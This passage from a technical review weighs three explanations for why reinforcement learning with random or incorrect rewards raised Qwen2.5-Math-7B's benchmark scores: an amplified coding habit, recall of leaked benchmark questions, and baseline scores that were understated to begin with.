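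The prompt result is weaker evidence than it appears, because almost any change of prompt strongly affects Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score. The model scored 68.8% with Latin placeholder text in the prompt, higher than with the instruction to use Python.

Shao and colleagues also trained models with a reward for any response that contained the word "python". After 20 steps, more than 99% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers used code, and the Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much as they had from the prompt. Other models improved little. But this reward is itself spurious, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves under many kinds of spurious reward, so the result can't separate the effect of code from other changes that such training causes.

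Forbidding code is a sharper test. In these runs, a response earned the reward only if it met the original condition and did not contain "python". The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B differed by reward:

- **Format:** the gains disappeared.
- **Incorrect label:** the gain on MATH-500 was as large as before, while the gains on AMC and AIME shrank but remained.
- **Ground truth:** the model still improved.

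The format result supports the code explanation well, but the incorrect-label result counts against any strong version of it. In the earlier incorrect-label run, 59% of the gain came from problems where the model switched to code. Yet removing the incentive to switch did not lower the model's score on MATH-500, so code was one way to reach the higher score but not a necessary one.

Shao and colleagues describe code reasoning as a case study, not a complete explanation, and the ICML version keeps the term "case study". They don't report an experiment that combines random rewards with a ban on code. Such a test would be hard to interpret, because a reward given only to responses without code is no longer random. For random rewards, the evidence for the code explanation therefore comes from the switching data and the clipping experiments.

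OLMo2-7B-SFT writes code constantly but badly. Format and incorrect-label rewards alone lowered its accuracy. With the ban on code, the same rewards raised it by 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively. A spurious reward can therefore help a model outside the Qwen family if the training also discourages a bad habit. This is probably the best evidence that habits matter in general, even though the habit differs from model to model.

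### Repetition, a second habit

Qwen2.5-Math models also tend to repeat themselves more than Llama 3 or OLMo 2 models do. Shao and colleagues noticed that answers with code often avoid this problem, so they tested the effect of discouraging repetition separately. They gave a reward of 0 to any response in which some string occurred more than ten times, and 1 to every other response. Both Qwen2.5-Math models improved on MATH-500 and AMC, while the other models barely improved or got worse.

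This offers one reason why the incorrect-label reward still worked without code. A response stuck in a loop never reaches an answer, so it can't match a label, right or wrong. If prose answers fail more often partly because they get stuck, some of the 33-point gap between code and prose reflects unfinished answers, and code may help more by keeping the model from getting stuck than by improving its mathematics. The repetition test can't show how large this effect is, because a reward for avoiding repetition is itself spurious, and the model responds to most spurious rewards.

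### Evidence from other studies of habits

The idea that a model's earlier habits determine what it gains from reinforcement learning is older than the spurious-reward results. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. (With 25, 30, 3 and 4, one can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.) Both models started with similarly low scores and received the same training with the PPO algorithm. Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

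Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits: checking results, abandoning a failing approach, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. To test whether this caused the difference in how much the models improved under reinforcement learning, they first fine-tuned Llama briefly on worked examples that displayed the habits. Llama then improved as much as Qwen or more. Examples with wrong solutions worked as well as those with right ones. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text left Llama at roughly 30–35% accuracy, so longer responses alone weren't enough.

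The researchers also continued pretraining Llama on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text, which another model had rewritten as questions and worked answers. After reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen when this text was rich in the four habits, but improved little when it was trained on a control set with few of them.

This is stronger causal evidence than exists for code reasoning, because the researchers installed the habits and then observed how training affected them. But it supports a narrower claim, since Gandhi and colleagues rewarded success at the puzzle. They argue that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviour that appears in successful responses. A random reward goes to successes and failures alike, so their argument doesn't explain how such a reward could amplify a useful habit.

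Later work has supported the link to pretraining but suggests that the role of habits is more complicated. *Echo Chamber* (2025) pretrained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters on known mixtures of data. Reinforcement learning then amplified one pattern from the mixture and suppressed the others. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that the choice of pattern can depend on the training problems. In its controlled tasks, the share of forward-style reasoning after training closely matched the share of problems that suited it, and the model solved nearly all of them. Behaviour such as backtracking may therefore become more common because it suits the training problems.

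A habit that becomes more common with training does not necessarily improve accuracy. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) compared "thinking" models, which write long chains of reasoning, with ordinary instruction-tuned models, using 15,282 responses from 15 models. Thinking models expressed uncertainty in 25–85% of responses, against 4–28% for the others, but among the text-only models, accuracy was 13.9 points lower when a response expressed uncertainty. Self-correction was also more common in thinking models, and it had a modest positive link with accuracy. Confidence that matched the quality of the reasoning had one of the strongest links with accuracy but was hardly more common in thinking models. That link may be inflated, because the model that labelled the responses had access to the correct answers. Even so, the study is a good reason not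 to conclude that code produced the gains just because it became more common.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a gain a surface habit can account for. Training Qwen3-4B-Base with correct rewards raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model consistently began its answers with "Alright", and forcing the untrained model to begin with that word raised its accuracy to 13.2%, about 35% of the gain. Using the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models disagreed, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not have the same effect. A simple habit thus explains a substantial part of this gain, but most of it depends on choices that suit the particular problem.

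Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether training amplifies old abilities or builds new ones depends on the model's starting point. If the model already produces complete correct solutions fairly often, training mainly makes them more frequent. If it has the separate skills but rarely combines them, training can sometimes teach the combination, provided complete solutions turn up often enough to earn rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved half of MATH-500 before training, so it belongs to the first group. Similarly, Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thinks elicitation describes small academic runs well but expects reinforcement learning with far more computing power to teach new behaviour.

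### Where Qwen's coding habit came from

Shao and colleagues conjecture, from a handful of examples, that Qwen2.5-Math-7B saw many code-assisted solutions in pretraining. When they changed 999 to 1000 in the base-six question, the model wrote much the same program and gave the correct output, 4344. When they reworded the question to ask how to express 999 objects using only the digits 0 to 5, the model treated it as a base-six problem but wrote no code. The same happened when the reworded question used 998 or 100. Whether the model writes code seems to depend more on a question's wording than on its mathematics. Losing the code did no obvious harm in these examples, since two of the three prose answers were right, including the one for 999, which the model had got wrong with code.

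Lambert makes a more specific guess in Interconnects, that Alibaba trained the model on synthetic problems made with the help of mathematical tools, including benchmark questions with only the numbers changed. He adds that nobody can be sure without the training data, which isn't public.

If he is right, habit and memory are hard to separate, because a model that has practised on near-copies of the test questions has learned both a method and something about the test. Although Yan and colleagues think the gains come mainly from memorised answers, they found some support for the habit explanation on LiveMathBench, their leak-free control benchmark. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which they attribute to better formatting and abilities the model already had. But the improvement was marginal, far smaller than on MATH-500.

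## The view that the models recall memorised benchmark answers

Wu and colleagues, the Fudan team that repeated the central experiment, think memorisation is the main explanation for the gains from spurious rewards. They argue that MATH-500 and similar benchmarks had leaked into Qwen2.5's training data, a problem known as *contamination*, and that spurious rewards led the model to retrieve what it had memorised. Their paper came out in July 2025 and appeared at the AI conference AAAI in 2026.

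Wu and colleagues also consider a rival explanation, that Qwen is so strong at mathematics that even noisy training helps it. If so, spurious rewards should also work on problems the model can't have seen, whereas gains that come from memory should disappear on those problems. To test this, they needed evidence that the benchmark questions had leaked into Qwen's training data, and then a training run on questions that hadn't leaked.

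### Finishing a question from its opening words

The test for leaks was to give each model only the first 40%, 60% or 80% of a question and have it continue with its most likely token at every step. The continuations were scored on *completion rate*, the share of questions whose missing part the model reproduced exactly, and *answer accuracy*, the share for which the continuation contained the correct final answer.

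One question from the 2024 AIME begins "Find the number of triples of nonnegative integers (a, b, c) satisfying". Given only this opening, Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced the two conditions of the real question, that the three numbers add up to 300 and that a longer expression built from their squares and products equals 6,000,000. Neither 300 nor 6,000,000 can be inferred from the opening. The model then wrote a Python program to search for the triples and gave its output as 601, which is correct. But it never ran the program, and 45,451 triples add up to 300, too many for the model to have checked in the text it wrote. It probably remembered the answer in this case, so some of the code discussed in the previous section may also have accompanied recalled answers.

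The table shows the results when the models saw 60% of each question. The last column gives Qwen's accuracy on complete questions, for comparison.

| Benchmark | Llama3.1-8B completes exactly | Qwen2.5-Math-7B completes exactly | Qwen answers correctly from 60% | Qwen answers correctly from 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 3.8% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 72.2% |
| AMC | 0% | 42.2% | 43.4% | 53.0% |
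| AIME 2024 | 0% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| MinervaMath | 0% | 0.4% | 2.9% | 14.7% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 7.0% |

When given part of a question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could supply the rest for many questions from MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024, but for none from AIME 2025 or the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which are newer than the model. On AIME 2024, it answered four of the 30 questions correctly whether it was given the whole text or only the first 40%. On MATH-500, it scored 53.6% when given 60% of each question as plain text, and 50.6% when given complete questions in its official chat template, the fixed text that marks a question as part of a dialogue.

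The answer accuracies are harder to interpret than the completion rates. Llama3.1-8B answered only 2.4% of the shortened MATH-500 questions, but it also answered only 1.6% of the complete ones, so its low score does not show whether it had memorised them. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct is a better comparison because it answered 43.6% of the complete questions. It answered 15.0% of those cut at 60%, keeping about a third of its score, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three quarters. This difference is large, but smaller than comparing Qwen's 53.6% with Llama3.1-8B's 2.4% suggests.

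The evidence is also weaker for AIME 2024 than for MATH-500, since the model completed only six of the 30 questions when given the first 60% of each. *Seirênes* (2026), a paper on self-play training, acknowledges that AIME 2024 may overlap with public training data but reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored only 10.2% on it before reinforcement learning. A model that had reliably memorised the solutions should have scored higher.

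### Later audits of the models and of the test

A model can complete a question it has never seen if the ending is predictable. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often this happens by giving seven models the openings of the 60 AIME questions from 2025 and 2026. With 40% or 60% of the text, no model reproduced the rest of any question exactly. With 80%, the models did so 8.6% of the time, because AIME questions often end in a short request such as "Find m+n", which is sometimes all that is left to complete. Predictable endings therefore do not explain the 54.6% figure. But Wu and colleagues' completion rates for 80% openings overstate memory, as their own data suggest, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five of the 30 AIME 2025 questions at that length.

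Anand also tested a looser rule that accepts close matches, but found it much less reliable when only a few words were missing. To correct for this, Anand counted a question only if models from other families mostly failed to complete it. At 60%, this left 11.4% of MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 5.8% for the 1.5B version, but no more than 1.6% for any model outside that family. The seven models tested did not include Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so these figures support the claim of leakage only for related models, and at a lower level.

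The test can also miss leakage. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, yet when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, it completed only 2.6% of them exactly. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap in Qwen3. The 8B base model completed 32.0% and the 14B base model 43.6%, while the post-trained versions completed 5.8% and 7.4%. Later training may have erased the memorised text, or it may only have made the models less likely to complete a partial question. A low completion rate in a post-trained model is therefore weak evidence that it was never trained on the benchmark.

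Like Qwen's training data, OLMo 2's contained MATH-500 questions. Anand searched it for a 15-word passage from the middle of each question and found a match for 183 of the 346 questions that were long enough. A search for 25-word passages, which are very unlikely to match by chance, found 77 of the 219 that were long enough.

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports Llama results from a different measure, CoDeC. CoDeC places other questions from the same benchmark before a given question and counts how often this makes the question's text *less* likely to the model, which CoDeC's designers treat as a sign of memorisation. On MATH, Qwen3-4B scored 45.9% and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct 51.2%. Pythia-1.4B, whose training data is older than the benchmark, scored 14.9%, so part of each score does not come from memorisation.

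If exposure to the test questions were enough, OLMo 2 and Llama should have gained from spurious rewards too. The memory explanation can still work if the gains depend on the model being able to recall the text, rather than only on the text being in its training data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B can often recall it, Llama3.1-8B mostly can't, and Yan and colleagues found no sign of such recall in OLMo 2.

### Training on newly generated arithmetic

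For the second part of their argument, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems, and named the collection RandomCalculation. The program starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100 and with fractions, squares and cubes made from them. To build a problem with $i$ steps, it takes an expression with $j$ steps and another with $i-1-j$ steps and joins them with a randomly chosen +, −, × or ÷. There are 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps. Since the program made them after Qwen2.5's release, they form a *clean benchmark*, one that can't have been in the model's training data. One of the five-step problems is

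$$45^2-\frac{94}{6}\Big/\left(\frac{76}{4}\Big/\frac{19}{5}-35^3\right)+81^2,$$

and its answer is 8586.00036544592.

With answers like this, a model would almost never earn a reward that is either 0 or 1. The researchers therefore gave partial credit. If $a$ is the model's answer and $b$ the correct one, the reward is

$$r=1-0.5\cdot\min(|a-b|,\,1)-0.5\cdot\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

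where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Half of the reward depends on the absolute error and half on the relative error. For the problem above, an answer of 8586 earns 0.9998. An answer of 8590 is off by more than 1, so it loses the first half, but its relative error is tiny and it still earns 0.4998. An answer of 0 earns practically nothing.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of a single length, either five or ten steps, and kept the other 300 for validation. They plotted the reward over 300 training steps and did not tabulate final scores, but the curves differ clearly:

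- **Correct rewards:** performance rose steadily and passed the best reward that the starting model had achieved in 16 attempts.
- **Random rewards:** Wu and colleagues ran this twice. Training was unstable, and the model stayed near its starting level or improved slightly. What little it gained faded when the problems grew from five steps to ten.
- **Incorrect labels:** the results were much like those for random rewards.
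- **Inverted rewards**, which are high when the correct reward is low: performance collapsed quickly.

Wu and colleagues attribute the small gains from spurious rewards to the model learning the answer format, and conclude that the experiment rules out mathematical strength as the explanation. The experiment shows that spurious rewards don't help Qwen2.5-Math-7B with every kind of mathematics, but RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new.

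A competition problem usually has several possible approaches and a short, exact answer, so a model can gain by switching to an approach that already works well for it. A long arithmetic expression leaves little choice of approach. The model has to carry many digits through every step without error, and a better style won't prevent errors. The habit explanation therefore predicts little or no gain on such expressions too.

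Qwen also isn't especially strong at this task, and its accuracy declines as the expressions get longer, so the experiment hardly tests whether spurious rewards work because a model is strong at a task. The experiment also differed in its training problems, reward scale and scoring method. New problems do not always remove the effect. *Probe with Participation Trophies* reports that random rewards produced large gains in some OLMo 2 snapshots on freshly generated word problems.

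The 2024 and 2025 AIME sets are a closer comparison because both consist of competition problems. Spurious rewards raised scores much more on the 2024 set. Given the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete six of the 30 questions from 2024 but none from 2025. This is probably better evidence of memorisation than the RandomCalculation results, although it rests on very few questions and the 2025 set may be harder.

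### Comparing answers before and after training

If training with spurious rewards only makes the model recall memorised answers, the wording of its responses should change little. Wu and colleagues compared the responses before and after training with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

| Reward | MATH-500 | RandomCalculation, 5 steps | RandomCalculation, 10 steps |
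|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.555 | 0.225 | 0.193 |
| Random | 0.601 | 0.247 | 0.251 |
| Incorrect label | 0.563 | 0.251 | 0.279 |

The model's responses changed much less on MATH-500 than on RandomCalculation, and its token probabilities also shifted less. The researchers take both results as signs of memorisation. Correct rewards changed the wording most, and the researchers interpret this as the model finding new lines of reasoning.

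However, the gap between the two benchmarks is about as large with correct rewards as with random ones, so it seems to reflect the kind of problem more than the kind of reward. A model may well write out the standard solution to a familiar algebra question in similar words twice, whereas in a long decimal calculation a single changed digit alters every line after it. The differences between rewards on MATH-500 are small, at most 0.046.

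They also measured, on 100 problems from each benchmark, the probability the models gave to each digit in the answers of the model trained with random rewards. On MATH-500, the probabilities were high before and after training, while on ten-step arithmetic they were more scattered. But a digit's probability depends on the text before it. After a line that ends in "8 / 2 =", any competent model will give 4 a high probability without remembering the question. High probabilities therefore show that the model was confident in its answers, but not whether it remembered them or worked them out from the preceding text.

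### Looking for recall inside the network

Yan and colleagues (ICML 2026) tried to detect the retrieval of memorised answers directly. They first looked at *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among four tokens. They measured perplexity on Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training and after 50, 100 and 150 steps with incorrect rewards.

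On MATH-500, Qwen's perplexity on the correct answers fell during training, while its perplexity on the full text, including the question, rose. Yan and colleagues call this the "Perplexity Paradox". They interpret this as a sign that the model learned a shortcut from the question to a stored answer, which weakened its general grasp of language. In Llama and OLMo, both kinds of perplexity rose. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's perplexity on the answers stayed high.

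Qwen2.5-Math-7B processes each token through 28 layers in turn. The researchers propose that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of memorised answers and that later layers convert the signal into output. Some of their evidence comes from changing the network and watching the effect, and the rest comes from observing it as it runs.

| What they did | Type of evidence | Result in Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
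|---|---|---|
| Tracked perplexity during training | Correlation | Fell for answers and rose for the full text on MATH-500 |
| Read off the token favoured at each layer | Correlation | In one example, a signal at layer 19 and the correct answer at layer 23 |
| Compared internal states on "leaked" and other questions | Correlation | Update directions differed most at layers 18–20 |
| Copied activations from the trained model into the untrained one | Intervention | Accuracy recovered well up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21 |
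| Returned layers 18–20 to their weights from before training | Intervention | Accuracy on "leaked" MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86% |
| Scaled ten selected neurons in layer 18 | Intervention | Accuracy fell by 3.8% or rose by 4.4% |
| Suppressed selected neurons on questions that a detector flagged | Intervention | 19 of 128 newly correct MATH-500 answers became wrong |

The interventions show that these parts of the network affect the answers. Interpreting this effect as recall depends on how Yan and colleagues chose the questions. They counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right after training. But a question that the model had learned to solve by better reasoning would also meet this definition, so calling these questions leaked assumes much of what the study is meant to show. They compared these questions with ones the model got right both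 times, which are presumably easier. Differences in internal states between the two groups may therefore reflect difficulty.

The study's own results also cast doubt on the label "leaked". In the test that restored the old weights in layers 18 to 20, the untrained model answered 78% of the "leaked" MATH-500 questions correctly, although by definition it should have failed them all. It must already have been able to answer most of them, and its earlier failures probably came from chance or from how the questions were presented. The study also treats MinervaMath as contaminated, but Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each question, could complete only one of the 272.

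Restoring the original weights in layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on the "leaked" questions. In the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the same change cut the number of correct answers from 15 to 1 out of 38. These layers matter for the gain but don't produce it alone. When the researchers kept the trained weights only in layers 18 to 22, accuracy on the "leaked" MinervaMath questions was 46%, below the untrained model's 50%.

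The neuron experiment is biased towards the memory explanation, because the researchers chose neurons partly for promoting the tokens of the correct answer. Amplifying such neurons should help the model answer correctly whether it recalls the answer or calculates it. However, scaling the neurons had no consistent effect on LiveMathBench, which fits the memory explanation.

The comparison with other models is hard to interpret. Copying activations recovered little accuracy in Llama, but Llama had hardly improved, so there was little to recover. Qwen3-8B had improved substantially under incorrect rewards, but its results in this test resembled those of Llama and OLMo, although it was closer to Qwen2.5-Math on some other measures. Yan and colleagues attribute this to weaker leakage in Qwen3, but it could equally mean that a Qwen model can improve without this retrieval mechanism.

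The last intervention gives the best idea of how many of the new correct answers depend on the mechanism. A detector at layer 19 flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, and the researchers halved the activity of 50 neurons on the flagged questions. Of the 128 answers, 19 became wrong again and 109 stayed right. Halving the activity may not fully block retrieval, so 19 could be an underestimate, but the test directly ties only about 15% of the new correct answers to the mechanism. Scores on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench stayed the same, as they had to, because the detector flagged none of those questions and so the researchers suppressed nothing.

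One of Yan and colleagues' examples can be read as ordinary calculation. The question gives the inequality −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8, whose solution has the form a < x < b, and asks for a + b. The solution is −1 < x < 5, so the answer is 4. In the run that the researchers present as successful retrieval, the model divides by 2, adds 1 and then adds the two bounds. In the failed run, it writes a program that omits adding 1 to the upper bound, which leaves b at 4. The model gives the output as 3, which is what the faulty program would print. The researchers noticed that some later layers still favoured the token "4" in the failed run and took this for the stored answer, but 4 is also the value of b in that program.

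### Whether memory produced the gain

The leakage tests show that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can recall many MATH-500 questions and often their answers. They were run before any reinforcement learning, so they can't show that the later gains came from better recall. The questions used in reinforcement learning were also separate from the test questions. For better recall to explain the gains, random rewards would have to strengthen a general tendency to retrieve memorised answers, which would then carry over to the test questions.

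Wu and colleagues explain the rise in score with the clipping rule. They argue that clipping favours tokens that are already very likely, and that memorised answers consist of such tokens, while the required answer format was unlikely at first. On their account, once training has taught the format, the model can produce the memorised answers. But learning the format would raise the score in the same way if the model worked the answers out, so we can't tell from the rise alone whether it recalled them.

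Wu and colleagues don't report whether the gains were concentrated on the questions that the model could complete from memory. Yan and colleagues come closest, by repeating the truncated-question tests on the questions that went from wrong to right after training. The trained model was better than the untrained one at both completing and answering these questions from partial text on MATH-500, but not on LiveMathBench. Better formatting would not explain why the model became better at reproducing the missing words of a question, so this is the most direct evidence that spurious training increases recall. However, the LiveMathBench control is small. The trained model got only 21 of the 100 questions right, so at most 21 can have gone from wrong to right.

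Memory could play a large role even if the clipping explanation that Shao and colleagues favour is right. Clipping amplifies behaviours that are already likely, and reciting a memorised answer could be one of them. Wu and colleagues reject the code explanation outright, but their examples of recall include Python programs, and none of their experiments separates the effect of code from that of recall.

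The most direct reply comes from another team, in *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They ran the completion test on a set of reasoning tasks called Operation, and neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B completed a single question at any length. Random rewards still improved Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these tasks. The team concludes that the underlying cause is the model's existing ability at the task, not contamination. Their result shows that such gains can occur without leakage. It leaves open how much of the gain on MATH-500 came from memory, because Qwen2.5-7B is good at that benchmark and can also recite part of it.

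## The view that the gains come from understated starting scores

The habit and memory explanations both assume that Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500, and try to explain the rise from there. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu doubt the starting score. Their 2025 audit of seven widely shared papers, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, argues that most of the papers tested the untrained model in conditions that made it look worse than it was. On this view, training taught the model to cope with those conditions, and its score rose towards a level it could have reached without training.

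If this view is right, a better prompt or better sampling settings would produce much of the improvement without any training. Chandak and colleagues found that in several cases the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does when tested properly. They conclude that the papers don't show how much the training methods help, not that the methods are useless.

### Random rewards with a higher starting score

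The audit uses a corrected starting score of 64.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 14.9 points higher than the one in *Spurious Rewards*. The table uses this corrected score to recalculate the gains after 300 steps. The last column instead uses 72.2%, which Wu and colleagues measured when they gave the untrained model each question as plain text.

| Reward | Final score | Gain from 49.4% | Gain from 64.3% | Gain from 72.2% |
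|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 | 6.3 |
| Majority vote | 76.5% | 27.1 | 12.2 | 4.3 |
| Incorrect label | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 | 1.3 |
| Random | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 | −1.4 |
| Format | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 | −9.0 |

With the corrected starting score, training on random rewards adds about 32 solved problems instead of 107. Halfway through training, the model had reached only 65.0%, so it had gained almost nothing by then.

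The correction also weakens the claim that random rewards work nearly as well as correct ones. It subtracts the same number of points from both gains, so the smaller gain shrinks by a larger proportion. Measured from a starting score of 64.3%, random rewards gave only 46% of the gain from correct rewards, compared with nearly three quarters before the correction.

### Where the corrected score comes from

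The 64.3% comes from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, a reproducibility study by Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues that appeared in April 2025, two months before *Spurious Rewards*. It is the mean of three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The researchers tuned the sampling settings for each model and used software that accepts equivalent forms of an answer, so 64.3% should be close to the model's best in that set-up.

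Prabhu was a senior author of this study and an author of the audit, so the two are not independent. But other groups had measured similar scores for the same untrained model. *SimpleRL-Zoo* reports 63.6% and *Absolute Zero* reports 64.8%. Alibaba's own figure is 55.4%, but it is for the full MATH test set rather than MATH-500, so it can't be used to decide which starting score is right.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also tested the other three untrained Qwen models that Shao and colleagues had used.

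| Untrained model | MATH-500 score in *Spurious Rewards* | Score in *A Sober Look* |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.0% | 3.3% |

The difference is about 15 points for both Qwen2.5-Math models, 23 points for Qwen2.5-7B and almost nothing for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the standard set-up doesn't add a fixed amount to every score. It may even understate what some models can do. The Instruct version of Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 57.5%, so the base model's 3.3% probably reflects how it writes its answers more than how little mathematics it knows. The study did not cover Llama or OLMo base models, whose starting scores could also be too low.

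### Why one model gets such different scores

A benchmark score depends on the test set-up as well as the model, and for Qwen2.5-Math-7B the text around the question matters most. Wu and colleagues tested models, without training them further, both with and without the official chat template. In each case they used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, and separately took the average score of 16 sampled answers. The template sharply lowered the scores of both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They attribute the drop to the base models having been trained on general text without the template, whereas the Instruct versions were trained with it.

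Researchers who repeated the spurious-reward experiment found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score mostly rose to the level the untrained model already reached with greedy decoding and no template. They concluded that the apparent gains largely reflect adaptation to the template.

The Latin placeholder text that raised the untrained model's score to 68.8% is a stranger case of the same kind, since it has nothing to do with mathematics. Shao and colleagues reported the gain as 19.4 points in a blog post that accompanied the first version of their paper. The placeholder text worked better than Qwen's default prompt, the *SimpleRL-Zoo* prompt and the prompt from *A Sober Look*. After 300 steps of training with random rewards, the model scored only two points higher than it had with the placeholder text. This comparison slightly understates the effect of training if the team tried many filler texts and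 kept the best, because the highest score in such a search is partly due to luck.

Without any change to its weights, then, Qwen2.5-Math-7B has scored all of the following on MATH-500:

| Test set-up | Measured by | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default system prompt | Shao and colleagues | 49.4% |
| Official chat template | Wu and colleagues | 50.6% |
| Standard set-up with tuned sampling | Hochlehnert and colleagues | 64.3% |
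| Response forced to begin by mentioning Python | Shao and colleagues | 64.4% |
| Question inside Latin filler text | Spurious Rewards team | 68.8% |
| Question as plain text | Wu and colleagues | 72.2% |

The highest and lowest scores are 22.8 points apart, slightly more than the whole gain from random rewards. But the 72.2% may overstate mathematical ability, because plain text is also the format in which the model recited leaked questions.

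Three other parts of the set-up can lower a score:

- **Answer extraction.** A model may correctly work out that a distance is 3√13 but state it in a sentence, without a box. A program that only looks inside boxes marks the answer wrong. A few worked examples in the prompt (*few-shot* prompting) can prevent this by showing the model the expected form.
- **Output length.** If the limit is too low, it cuts some responses off before they reach an answer. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lower limits reduced accuracy, especially on problems that need long solutions.
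- **Decoding.** The *temperature* setting controls how often the model departs from its most likely next token, and a temperature of 0 means never. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied it from 0 to 1 on nine models trained to write out long reasoning. Scores changed by up to 15 points, and the best ones came at higher temperatures.

### The other six papers in the audit

Chandak and colleagues did not rerun the models. They compared each paper's starting score with Alibaba's official figure or with the one in *A Sober Look*. A summary of the audit by Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, gives the suspected fault in each of the other six papers:

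- *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* rewards a model for being certain of its own output. On GSM8K, the untrained model often failed to use the required answer format. When it could put its answers in boxes, it scored higher than the trained model.
- *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* is the one-shot method that Shao and colleagues tested on other model families. It reports a rise from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The audit blames an unsuitable temperature and differences between the tests before and after training.
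- *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* presents Intuitor, which uses the model's confidence in its own text as the reward. The trained model did not beat the official few-shot score of the untrained one.
- *Reinforcing General Reasoners without Verifiers* presents VeriFree, which does without an answer checker and trains the model to give the reference answer a higher probability. Its comparison used a temperature of 0, which according to Qwen3's documentation makes the model perform worse.
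- *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization* trains a model to concentrate probability on the outputs it already prefers. The suspected fault is again a very low temperature.
- *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* rewards answers that agree with the model's other answers. Its starting scores were much lower than those other researchers had measured, possibly because of the temperature or the prompt.

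Alibaba's official scores come from few-shot tests, in which the prompt includes worked examples, while many of the trained models were tested without any. Chandak and colleagues concede that this comparison is not entirely fair, but argue that a method presented as improving reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt, which require no training.

This objection applies less to the one-shot method than to some of the others. If the starting score is 51.7%, as in *A Sober Look*, the method still adds 21.9 points, more than half of the reported 37.6.

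Temperature is also a doubtful explanation for its low starting score. Tianle Wang, in *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, reran the one-shot code and measured 39.8% for the untrained model. The model did better at a temperature of 0 than at 0.6, the reverse of what Hochlehnert and colleagues saw in their reasoning models. The best temperature evidently depends on the model, so a low setting doesn't always reduce the score.

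Wang also trained the model without any reward, keeping only a term that pushes it towards more varied output. Within 60 steps the score rose 24 points to 63.8%. About half of that gain would disappear if the starting score were 51.7%. The entropy-minimisation paper in the audit reports gains from pushing a model towards less varied output. The two studies used different set-ups, but it is easier to see how opposite changes could both help if the untrained models were performing well below their best.

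### Variation between runs, machines and laboratories

Scores on small benchmarks vary even with careful testing. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran their nine reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. Scores varied by as much as 15 points on the 2024 AIME and 13 on a 40-question AMC set. Running the same model on five computing clusters changed its AIME score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds. Two popular testing programs both scored one model at 26.6%, but they scored another at 22.2% and 17.7%. The researchers recommend at least ten seeds for benchmarks of this size.

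Chance of this kind matters much less on MATH-500, which is far larger. The standard deviation for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is 0.5 points, so an unlucky seed cannot explain a 15-point difference in starting scores. The prompt and other test settings are far more likely causes.

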